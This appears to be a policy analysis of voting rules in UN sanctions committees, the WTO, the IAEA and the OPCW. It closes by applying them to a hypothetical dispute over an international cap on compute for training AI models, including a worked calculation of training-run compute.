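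Under the UN Security Council's guidelines for the committee, as amended in March 2023, if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays and the matter ends. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the chair circulates the proposal and members have ten working days to object. If nobody objects, the name comes off the list. If somebody does, it still comes off 60 days after the chair circulated the proposal, unless all fifteen members object in writing or one of them asks the chair to send the case to the Council.

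The committee removed Dumont on 21 February 2025, exactly 60 days after the presentation. If the chair had circulated the proposal on the day of the presentation and nobody had objected, his name should have come off the list in early January. The dates suggest that at least one member objected and failed to stop the removal, but the committee has published nothing that confirms this.

The power to refer a case to the Council is a large loophole. The sanctions stay in force until the Council decides, so a permanent member could in theory refer a case and then veto the resolution to remove the name. It would have to cast that veto in public, to keep sanctions on one person whom an independent reviewer had recommended removing. There is no public sign that any member has done this, or that all fifteen have ever united against a recommendation.

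By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases through this process. It granted 72 petitions (69%), which took 67 people and 28 entities off the list, and refused 33. The voting rule alone doesn't explain the 69% rate, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to petition. The refusals suggest that the Ombudsperson doesn't recommend removing everyone who asks.

The same 60-day rule applies when the government that originally proposed a name asks to remove it. If any other government asks, one objection is enough to keep the name on the list. Names can stay there for years. In May 2026 the committee removed Mustafa Hajji Muhammad Khan, an Al-Qaida courier, more than 13 years after he reportedly died in a drone strike in October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). He had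 remained under a travel ban until then.

The Ombudsperson's weak point is the office itself. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) complained that the holder had no UN travel document, which can be a security risk on trips to interview petitioners, and no authority over the office's own staff. In March 2025 Malanjum announced that he would resign from October. His letter describes a consultancy contract that depended on the yearly budget, slow translation that delayed decisions, and an interview he had to cancel because the UN had no money for the trip. (The committee gave him two more months, and he made the trip later.)

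Few people were using the procedure by then. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) reported no new petitions in the six months to September 2024, and Malanjum accepted one in the next six months. He thought some people on the list might not know they could petition.

### Trade disputes

Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), members adopted the reports of dispute panels by consensus. The losing government was one of those members, so it could block the ruling. Because losing governments had been doing this, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding reversed the default when it took effect in 1995.

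Suppose one WTO member complains that another's tariff breaks the rules. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, must set up a panel by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless the members agree by consensus not to. The panel hears both sides and writes a report. The Body adopts the report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or all the members present agree to reject it. Rejection would need the winner's agreement, so adoption is practically automatic. This rule, called reverse consensus, also applies to the appeal ruling and to permission for the winner to retaliate if the loser doesn't comply.

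But WTO members still appointed the appeal judges by ordinary consensus. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments for years, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one.

This gave losing governments back their old power to block a report. The Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without enough judges stays pending. Indonesia filed such an appeal in December 2022, after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did the same a month later over its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union and other members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the agreement binds only the governments that join.

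The American complaints about the judges may have had merit, and a reversed default makes it harder to correct a court that goes too far. WTO members had no realistic way to reject a bad ruling, so the United States blocked the appointment of judges instead.

### Inspecting a suspected chemical weapons site

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state that it suspects of a breach. It sends the request simultaneously to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and to the organisation's 41-member Executive Council. The director-general checks that the request is complete and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

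The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Executive Council's members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, whereas the sanctions committees have no rule against members judging their own case.

Once inspectors arrive in the country, the accused state has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. It can still negotiate over what they see there, to protect unrelated secrets.

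The convention took effect in 1997, and there is no record of any state requesting a challenge inspection, so the voting rule has never been tested. Lack of suspicion can't be the reason, because governments have publicly accused each other of breaches. They may fear that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may also have deterred some cheating. A voting rule that makes approval easy is of little use if no government wants to request an inspection.

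### The Iran snapback

In Resolution 2231, adopted in 2015, the Council endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and provided for an end to its earlier sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. The drafters therefore made the Council vote instead on whether to keep sanctions relief.

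A state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt a resolution, the old sanctions returned at the end of the thirtieth day. The veto therefore favoured sanctions, because the United States, the United Kingdom or France could restore them by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use a veto to stop this.

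The United Kingdom, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted for a draft to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. Under the resolution's terms, the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

An earlier attempt failed because the Council disagreed about who was entitled to start the process. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States sent a notification, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen members disputed this, the Council's president declined to act, and no vote took place. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but other governments acted as if they were not. China and Russia raised a similar objection to the European notification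 in 2025.

The snapback also covered only the sanctions themselves, so China and Russia could still block the Iran committee's chair and experts.

### How much it takes to stop an action

| Decision | Deciding body | Needed to stop the action | Result of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a name to a sanctions list | Sanctions committee (15 members) | One objection | The name stays off |
| Removing a name on the Ombudsperson's recommendation | 1267 Committee (15) | All 15 objections; one member can refer the case to the Council | The name comes off after 60 days, or stays on until the Council decides |
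| Adopting a trade panel's report | WTO Dispute Settlement Body (all WTO members) | Consensus against it; an appeal suspends adoption | The report is adopted, unless an appeal is pending |
| Carrying out a challenge inspection | Executive Council for chemical weapons (41) | 31 votes within 12 hours | The inspectors go |
| Restoring the Iran sanctions under Resolution 2231 | Security Council (15) | Nine votes to continue the relief, and no veto | The sanctions return after 30 days |

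Full reverse consensus makes it hard to block bad proposals as well as good ones. If each of fifteen members independently had a 90% chance of opposing a proposal, all fifteen would oppose it only about 21% of the time, so nearly four in five such proposals would pass. In the Executive Council, where it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection, the same level of opposition would stop it about 99% of the time, even if both parties to the dispute held seats and could not vote.

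A three-quarters rule seems the better design when a single government can start the process, because it stops a request that almost everyone recognises as abusive. Reverse consensus is safer when an independent person or panel, such as the Ombudsperson or a trade panel, has already examined the case. The snapback had neither safeguard. Any one participant could start it, and one permanent member could make sure it went through. Governments probably accepted this because they knew exactly which sanctions would return, and the Council had adopted all of them before.

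### Proposals to change the committees

Reformers have mostly tried to make the committees more consistent and fairer to people on the lists, and have left the consensus rule for new listings alone. In 2015, a High Level Review of UN sanctions run by Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden proposed a standing technical committee of sanctions experts from the fifteen Council members' missions. It would have interpreted similar measures the same way across all regimes and proposed standard guidelines. A sanctions committee could have departed from those guidelines only if its own resolutions required it.

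Standard guidelines could have helped, for example by giving every committee the same time limit on holds. But the experts would have represented the same fifteen governments, and a member that wanted to protect a company could still have objected to listing it.

Sweden and Chile suggested several other changes in a Council debate in February 2016, recorded in the UN Security Council's *7620th meeting* (2016). Sweden wanted committees to report to the Council in public, review their lists routinely and have their chairs appointed earlier. Chile asked the Council to extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to other committees. Neither proposed letting a committee add a name over a member's objection. China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, urged members to seek consensus and not to force through texts on which they seriously disagreed.

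In a much smaller change that July, all ten elected members, acting as committee chairs, agreed that the Secretariat could circulate some letters, including the lists of pending holds, without waiting for a chair to act. Listing and exemption requests still had to go through the chair. *Administrative delineation of correspondence agreed by ten sanctions committee Chairs* (Sievers and Daws, 2016) calls this unprecedented because the ten had set common standards without the stated agreement of the permanent members. It also connects the agreement with frustration over the failure of larger reforms.

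The 1267 Committee's guidelines go further by requiring a member that places a hold to give a reason and report on its progress after three months. The committee must then pass those updates on to the government that proposed the name.

On 19 July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2744, which strengthened the Focal Point for De-listing for every regime except the 1267 Committee's. The new focal point can speak to petitioners directly and gather information from several sources, and the committee must give them a reason for its decision, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures for People, Entities to Get Off Sanctions*.

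The resolution didn't reverse the default, however. A state still has to recommend that a petition go forward before the committee must decide on it. Switzerland's representative regretted this in the debate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting to Receive Requests* (2024). A petitioner on the Haiti list therefore stays on it if no state makes that recommendation, whereas a petitioner on the Al-Qaida list comes off once the Ombudsperson recommends delisting.

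The Council asked the Secretary-General to name the new focal point within three months. The United Nations' *Procedures for delisting* explains that the resolution's new procedures apply only from that appointment. The Council also created an informal working group on general sanctions questions, but Russia insisted that the group must not encroach on the committees' authority.

### Why removals but not listings?

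Courts gave governments a practical reason to accept the Ombudsperson. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Al-Qaida list, because he was given no fair chance to contest the evidence. European governments had to choose between obeying the Council and obeying their own courts, and a credible review in New York offered a way to avoid that choice. In 2016 Chile's representative likewise warned that a lack of due process made it hard for some states to implement sanctions. No court has put similar pressure on the Council to add names.

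A removal is also easier to accept because it ends the obligations that a listing creates for every UN member. This appeals to governments that think the Council uses sanctions too readily. In the 2024 debate, Russia said that sanctions should be applied "in an exceedingly cautious way". The United States worried about lifting sanctions too early but still sponsored the resolution with Malta.

The larger obstacle to a reversed default for listings is that governments propose the names. Under full reverse consensus, a proposal would fail only if all fifteen members objected, including the one that made it, so any member could put anybody on the list. A three-quarters rule wouldn't reassure the permanent members much either. Stopping a listing would take 12 of the 15 members, so any four could impose one. The United States, the United Kingdom and France would have needed one more vote to list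 the Russian ships in 2018, and China and Pakistan would have needed two more to list the Baloch groups.

The committees could deal with this by letting only a panel of experts start the process. A name the panel recommended would then go on the list unless most members objected. That would be the closest equivalent to the Ombudsperson. But the permanent members would have to give the experts power over the members' own companies and partners, and Russia and China have been unwilling to let some panels exist.

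The permanent members gave up much less with the Ombudsperson. All five regard Al-Qaida and ISIL as enemies, so a mistaken removal would rarely hurt one of them and benefit another. The names on the North Korea and Libya lists matter more in disputes between the permanent members, which may be why the Council kept the old default for those lists in 2024.

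## How do the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies separate findings from responses?

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), professional staff investigate and report in their own name, and member states then vote on how to respond. An accused state can dispute a report but can't put a hold on it. In a sanctions committee, one member can stop both the finding and the response, as Russia and China did over North Korea's oil cap.

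Governments at both agencies also vote on whether a state has broken its obligations, a step between the fact-finding and the response. IAEA inspectors can report uranium at an undeclared site, but only the agency's Board of Governors can rule that the state is in "non-compliance".

### From an inspection to the Security Council

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and lets inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the 35-member Board, normally every quarter. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States published by the UK government, describes this duty. The Security Council decides whether to impose UN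 sanctions.

Iran's case began when inspectors detected traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003, while Iran says its nuclear work is entirely peaceful, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, after Iran had left the agency's main concerns unresolved for more than six years.

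Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The vote probably didn't cause the attack, since an operation of that kind takes much longer than a day to plan. But the timing made it easy for Iran to treat the agency's findings and the bombing as parts of the same campaign.

The attacks stopped all inspections. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume them, and by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to an IAEA statement (2025). Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Another war began on 28 February 2026. The agency's inspectors had no access to any Iranian nuclear facility in the last reporting period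 before the September 2026 Board meeting.

The Board had meanwhile put off telling the Security Council, giving Iran more time in June 2025 and at four later meetings. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to three to refer the case. China, Niger and Russia voted against, eight members abstained, and one didn't vote because it was behind on its payments. Russia and China together could not block the referral, though under a consensus rule Niger alone could have.

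The four sponsors called the duty to report mandatory, but the Board had treated it as optional for fifteen months. It used this discretion in Iran's favour, hoping for better cooperation. Because governments could postpone the report five times, reporting is in practice a political decision, whatever the Statute requires.

### What the referral changed

The referral gave the Security Council a formal ruling but few new facts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows that Grossi was already sending his reports on Iran to the Council in parallel, as the Board had asked him to do in November 2025.

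The Council met on Iran the next day. China's representative, Sun Lei, voted against the agenda, according to Arab News. Russia and China had also blocked the Iran committee's report for the fourth quarter in a row. A referral is meant to open the way to sanctions, but the Council's members couldn't agree whether the earlier sanctions on Iran were still in force. A week later Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel.

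Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He was right about new sanctions, but the process put the dispute on record. In the Board's debate, both sides quoted the same report by Grossi. The four sponsors cited his conclusion that the lack of access was "a matter of proliferation concern", while Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, cited a paragraph recording that the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Najafi also said that Iran's written objections had been circulated as a numbered document. By contrast, the public never got the 1718 panel's report of August 2018 or Russia's written objections.

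The IAEA is less open than this may suggest. Grossi's reports are labelled "For official use only", though the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is on its public website. The Board voted in a closed meeting, and reporters got the result from anonymous diplomats. Even so, the public knew the same day which three governments had voted against.

None of this gave inspectors access to any of the bombed facilities. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency can't verify what has happened to the material since, so it has no finding to report on the question that matters most to governments.

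### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks, and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated later attacks. Its role was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to identify who (Al-Bab, 2020).

In August 2015 the Security Council created a second body to identify those responsible, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW. The vote was unanimous, according to UN News (2017), so Russia, Syria's ally, voted for it. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for the release of sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. They also blamed ISIL for two attacks, at Marea and Um-Housh.

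The Council didn't punish anyone for these attacks. It failed to agree on sanctions in February 2017, as Uruguay's representative recalled that November in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. Later that year, Russia turned against the investigation itself, vetoing the renewal of its mandate on 24 October and again on 16 November, each time against 11 votes in favour. On 17 November Russia also vetoed a 30-day extension proposed by Japan, which had won 12 votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, and the mandate expired at midnight.

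Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the attack sites and lacked a full chain of custody, an unbroken record of who had held each piece of evidence. This criticism was reasonable, and other members shared parts of it. China, Bolivia and Egypt wanted more site visits, and Ethiopia doubted some of the conclusions on Khan Shaykhun but voted for renewal. The investigators had explained that they did not visit the sites because too much time had passed and the area was unsafe.

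Russia offered its own draft, which would have continued the investigation and sent teams to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase. It would also have had the Council express regret over flaws that might cast doubt on the conclusions. Members could therefore continue the investigation only by also criticising its findings, and the draft received four votes. Egypt's ambassador, Amr Abdellatif Aboulatta, probably had the best answer, which was for the Council to decide on the mandate separately from the contents of the reports. He had supported the October renewal because it kept the two separate.

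Sweden's ambassador warned that attacks might increase without the investigators. Within five months, chlorine attacks took place at Saraqib and Douma. But government forces had also used sarin while the investigators were at work, so it isn't clear how much their presence had deterred attacks.

### The vote of June 2018

After the vetoes, a group of governments took the question to the OPCW's Conference, where every member state has a vote and Russia has no veto. At a special session in June 2018, members considered a proposal from the United Kingdom and 30 other countries that the organisation's own staff should identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. They rejected five amendments, then adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

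The decision needed a two-thirds majority, according to Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018). The 82 votes in favour were 77% of those cast for or against but only 62% if abstentions are included, so the proposal passed because abstentions didn't count. Opponents would have needed 42 votes to block it, whereas in the Security Council Russia had needed only its own vote.

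In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), member states also decided that the staff would report their results to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The Executive Council considers whether a state has complied, and in especially grave and urgent cases takes the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

Majority voting got the investigation started, but it made agreement harder elsewhere. Russia and its allies tried to limit the new powers that November and lost by 82 votes to 30, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. They also challenged the organisation's budget, so members, who usually passed it by consensus, had to vote on it for the first time. The dispute spread to the UN, where a yearly resolution on the chemical weapons treaty, usually agreed by consensus, passed its committee vote by 148 to 7 with 23 abstentions, according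 to CBW Events.

### What the investigators found, and what states did

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. In its first report, in April 2020, it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. On 25 March a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital, affecting at least 30 people. On 30 March a jet dropped a sarin bomb that affected at least 60.

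The team later attributed the chlorine attack at Saraqib to the Syrian air force. It blamed the Douma attack on an elite government unit whose helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. In January 2026 it added an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, which injured 35 people whom the team could name. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the team attributed to President Bashar al-Assad's forces. The six don't include a 2015 attack at Marea, which the team covered in its fourth report.

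For the OPCW's (2026) report on Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, assessed 53 witness statements and used data on 13 samples. It studied corrosion inside the gas cylinder and damage to its brass valve, and considered whether somebody had staged the scene. The Fact-Finding Mission had received the remnants in April 2017, six months after the attack, and the OPCW could not confirm where they had been before then. Russia's objection about chains of custody therefore still had some merit, but the team could check the remnants against plenty of other evidence.

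Member states responded to the first report in two steps. In July 2020 the Executive Council set out measures that Syria had to complete. In April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, including its votes in both bodies, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran opposed the suspension. Although no OPCW member had received this penalty before, it was mild for a gas attack on a hospital.

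The suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure, so the staff would decide when Syria had met the conditions. Assad fled the country in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. In November 2025 the Conference stopped making reinstatement depend on the staff's assessment and let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights after considering "any progress made" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision, according to DW.

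The work was far from complete. Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In early November 2026, OPCW staff were still finding what was probably chemical weapons equipment, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. It was still reasonable to reward a new government for opening the country. Because findings were separate from responses, states could lift the penalty without retracting anything the investigators had written about Assad.

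### Where politics gets in

Russia, Syria and Iran have all argued that the agencies' findings are political. Assad's foreign ministry called the Saraqib report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Najafi accused the IAEA's staff of "semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting". These complaints are self-serving, but the argument behind them is serious. Governments choose an agency's director, set its budget and write its mandate, so before any investigation starts, they have already influenced what the staff can find.

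A mandate can build a disputed legal position into an inspector's report, as the IAEA's work on Iran shows. Since November 2025 the agency's Board has required Director General Rafael Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with Security Council resolutions that the Western members consider restored. Iran, Russia and China say those resolutions have ended. Inspectors can count centrifuges without taking a side in that dispute, but reporting on compliance with the resolutions means treating them as still in force. The Board made that choice, so it isn't evidence that the inspectors were biased.

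The standard of proof matters at least as much. The OPCW team reports a finding when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe it, as other international inquiries do. By that standard, the North Korea panel, which insisted on "definitive evidence", would almost certainly have reported a breach of the oil cap. Someone has to choose between these standards, and laboratory analysis can't settle that choice.

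The Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance rested on Iran's failure to resolve the agency's concerns, which can be established without proof that Iran diverted nuclear material to another use. Najafi argued that this standard was too low. He read the Statute as requiring credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and the agency has never reported such a diversion by Iran. But requiring proof of diversion would reward obstruction, because a state could avoid the finding by keeping inspectors away from the material.

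Iran has a better case about access during the war. Najafi said Iran could not safely admit inspectors to facilities under attack, and the agency had withdrawn its own staff. The United States replied that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, "a worse and more constant war zone". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the United States was bombing Iran while sponsoring the resolution. Still, the war can't excuse Iran's silence before June 2025, or fully explain why Iran abandoned the Cairo agreement during a pause in the fighting.

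Western governments replied mainly by calling the IAEA's work "professional, independent, and impartial", in the words of the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Praise from governments that like the results is weak evidence of impartiality. There is stronger evidence in the agency's own record, because it has not claimed to have found diversion, although that finding would have suited Iran's opponents. Najafi himself also relied on its 2015 assessment and the Board's decision to close the case that year. Similarly, the joint investigators on Syria blamed ISIL as well as the government.

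Syria also provided a partial test of the findings. In 2018, the OPCW's members reasoned that a government still using chemical weapons could not have declared and destroyed them all. In May 2026, after gaining access to the country, the organisation reported dozens of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). This supports the 2018 reasoning, though it doesn't show who dropped any particular cylinder. The investigators also asked Assad's government for evidence on Kafr Zeita, but could not obtain "any concrete information" to support its version.

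So the line between fact and politics is blurred but still useful. Russia could argue in public that an investigator should have visited Khan Shaykhun, and other governments could judge the argument. It is much harder for them to judge a member's objection to unnamed "elements" of a confidential report.

### What one state can still block

The accused state can usually block access. Doing so may breach its obligations, but neither agency can enter a building by force, and the OPCW team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. The team got full access to Syria for an investigation only after Assad's government had fallen. Challenge inspections are supposed to make refusal harder, but no state has requested one. A government can also admit inspectors but exclude the ones it fears most. Iran barred uranium enrichment experts from the IAEA's team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*.

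| Step | Nuclear agency (IAEA) | Chemical weapons agency (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a site | The accused state can refuse in practice | The accused state can refuse in practice |
| Obtaining documents and witnesses | Any state can withhold what it controls | Any state can withhold what it controls |
| Reporting the facts | No single state can block it | No single state can block it |
| Ruling on non-compliance | No single state; the Board votes | No single state; member states vote |
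| Referring the case to the Security Council | No single state; the Board votes | No single state; member states vote |
| Imposing UN sanctions | Any permanent member, by veto | Any permanent member, by veto |

A permanent member can also close an investigation whose mandate the Security Council has to renew, as Russia did in 2017. Russia could not close the team that the OPCW's members created the following year, because ending that team's mandate would take a vote in The Hague.

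## What would the consensus rule do to a disputed finding about AI?

The Security Council has no AI committee, and no agreement on artificial intelligence gives the Council or a committee of its members the task of judging whether a state has complied. Any prediction of how such a committee would handle a disputed finding has to rest on the sanctions committees' record and on researchers' proposals, none of which is in force.

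### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has met on AI every year since 2023. The United Kingdom organised the first meeting, on 18 July 2023, and the United States organised another on 19 December 2024. Greece, France, South Korea and three states outside the Council arranged another in April 2025. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists all three meetings and marks each "No voting".

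In September 2025 South Korea chaired a debate and asked governments what role the Council should have. Their answers differed widely, according to the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington. The United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, a change of tone from the debate it had hosted less than a year earlier. Russia said the Council would duplicate the work of other UN forums. France wanted the Council to discuss AI in cooperation with those forums, and Slovenia suggested regular briefings.

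On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to keep following AI's implications for the Council's mandate. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center notes that they took no position on how to govern AI, and links the careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, asked the Council for international safety standards on 23 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to share best practices. France's foreign minister called for an international framework to regulate AI, and China's ambassador for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The day before, President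 Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

The Council seems unlikely to create a committee on AI compliance soon. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* concludes that a dedicated subsidiary body would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists. It also finds that the Council lacks regular access to technical expertise on AI and struggles to establish who is responsible for AI-related harm. A compliance committee would need both that expertise and the ability to establish responsibility.

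### Proposals that rely on the Council

Several researchers have still proposed agreements under which violations could reach the Council. Most of these would limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a cap of 10²⁴ operations. States would report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council. The articles on reporting and on disputes contain no voting rule, so the Council would presumably handle a report under its existing rules, including the veto.

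*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as its model, including escalation to the Security Council, and describes the Council's enforcement as collective. That description fits the Council of 2017, which unanimously tightened sanctions on North Korea, better than the Council of 2026. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same nuclear regime. States with Council vetoes can protect themselves and their allies from referral and sanctions, so an AI body would need some way to prevent this.

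Other proposals rely less on the Council. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several that would create a new agency or commission. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes closer scrutiny of training runs above an agreed threshold, and developers that persistently failed to comply would lose their certification. Someone would still have to establish that a run had crossed the threshold.

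The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of only the United States and China. All "proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and each member can also veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. An appeal to the UN Security Council comes later, as one of the steps a state should normally try before resorting to sabotage or force.

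The consensus rule would recreate the sanctions committees' problem with two members instead of fifteen. If China accused an American company, the Executive Council could declare a violation only with American consent, because its decision rules don't require an accused member to stand aside. Surprise inspections of suspected sites would need consensus too. Scher and colleagues model these on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections and use the same name, but the convention's inspections go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them.

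One rule in the draft does put the burden on the developer. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either government can stop a declared run by refusing. If a company in one of the two countries hides its run instead, its own government can block the accusation without the other's agreement.

### A hypothetical training run

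In this invented case, an agreement caps any single training run at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in the two drafts above. The Security Council has given the agreement a panel of inspectors and a committee with the same rules as the Haiti sanctions committee. The inspectors suspect a company whose home country (the host state) is a permanent member. They infer from satellite images, power consumption and sales records that the company used 100,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

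The total number of operations is the number of chips times their top speed times the number of seconds times the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of top speed that the chips actually reach, which is always below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so full utilisation would give about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows the totals at more realistic levels of utilisation, and for a 90-day run.

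| Utilisation | Operations in 30 days | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (about half the cap) | 1.6 × 10²⁶ (over the cap) |
| 40% | 10.4 × 10²⁵ (just over the cap) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ (over the cap) |
| 50% | 13.0 × 10²⁵ (over the cap) | 3.9 × 10²⁶ (over the cap) |

The 30-day finding depends on an assumption about the company's utilisation. The company broke the cap if its utilisation was above about 39%, and kept to it otherwise. If the inspectors know only that the figure lay between 20% and 50%, and every value in that range is equally likely, the chance of a breach is 38%. In a similar calculation, Scher and colleagues call 50% "realistic but optimistic", which either side in this dispute could cite in its favour.

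The 90-day finding is much more robust, because the company would have broken the cap at any utilisation above 13%. At 20%, the finding would hold even if a third of the chips had been doing something else. But it depends on the company having done only one run. If the company had trained three separate models for 30 days each, each run would have used only about half the cap at 20% utilisation, so this example assumes that the inspectors have good evidence of a single model.

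The counting method also affects the total. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and Scher and colleagues' arithmetic implies that an H100 does about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Their draft counts whichever total is higher. If the company used the 8-bit format, even the 30-day run at 20% utilisation would come to about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the cap. Without an agreed counting rule in advance, members could argue about this for as long as they argued about converting tons of fuel into barrels.

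A lower cap would produce different doubtful cases. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations, nobody could sensibly dispute the 30-day finding, since the company would have broken the cap even at 0.4% utilisation. But about 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation could reach that cap in a month, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that inspectors could find a data centre that small.

### One hold for either finding

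Suppose the chair circulates the 30-day finding for approval, and the host state places a hold and asks how the inspectors know the utilisation. A careful government with no stake might well do the same. If the chair circulates the 90-day finding, the host state can still place a hold and ask the same question, even though no plausible answer would change the result.

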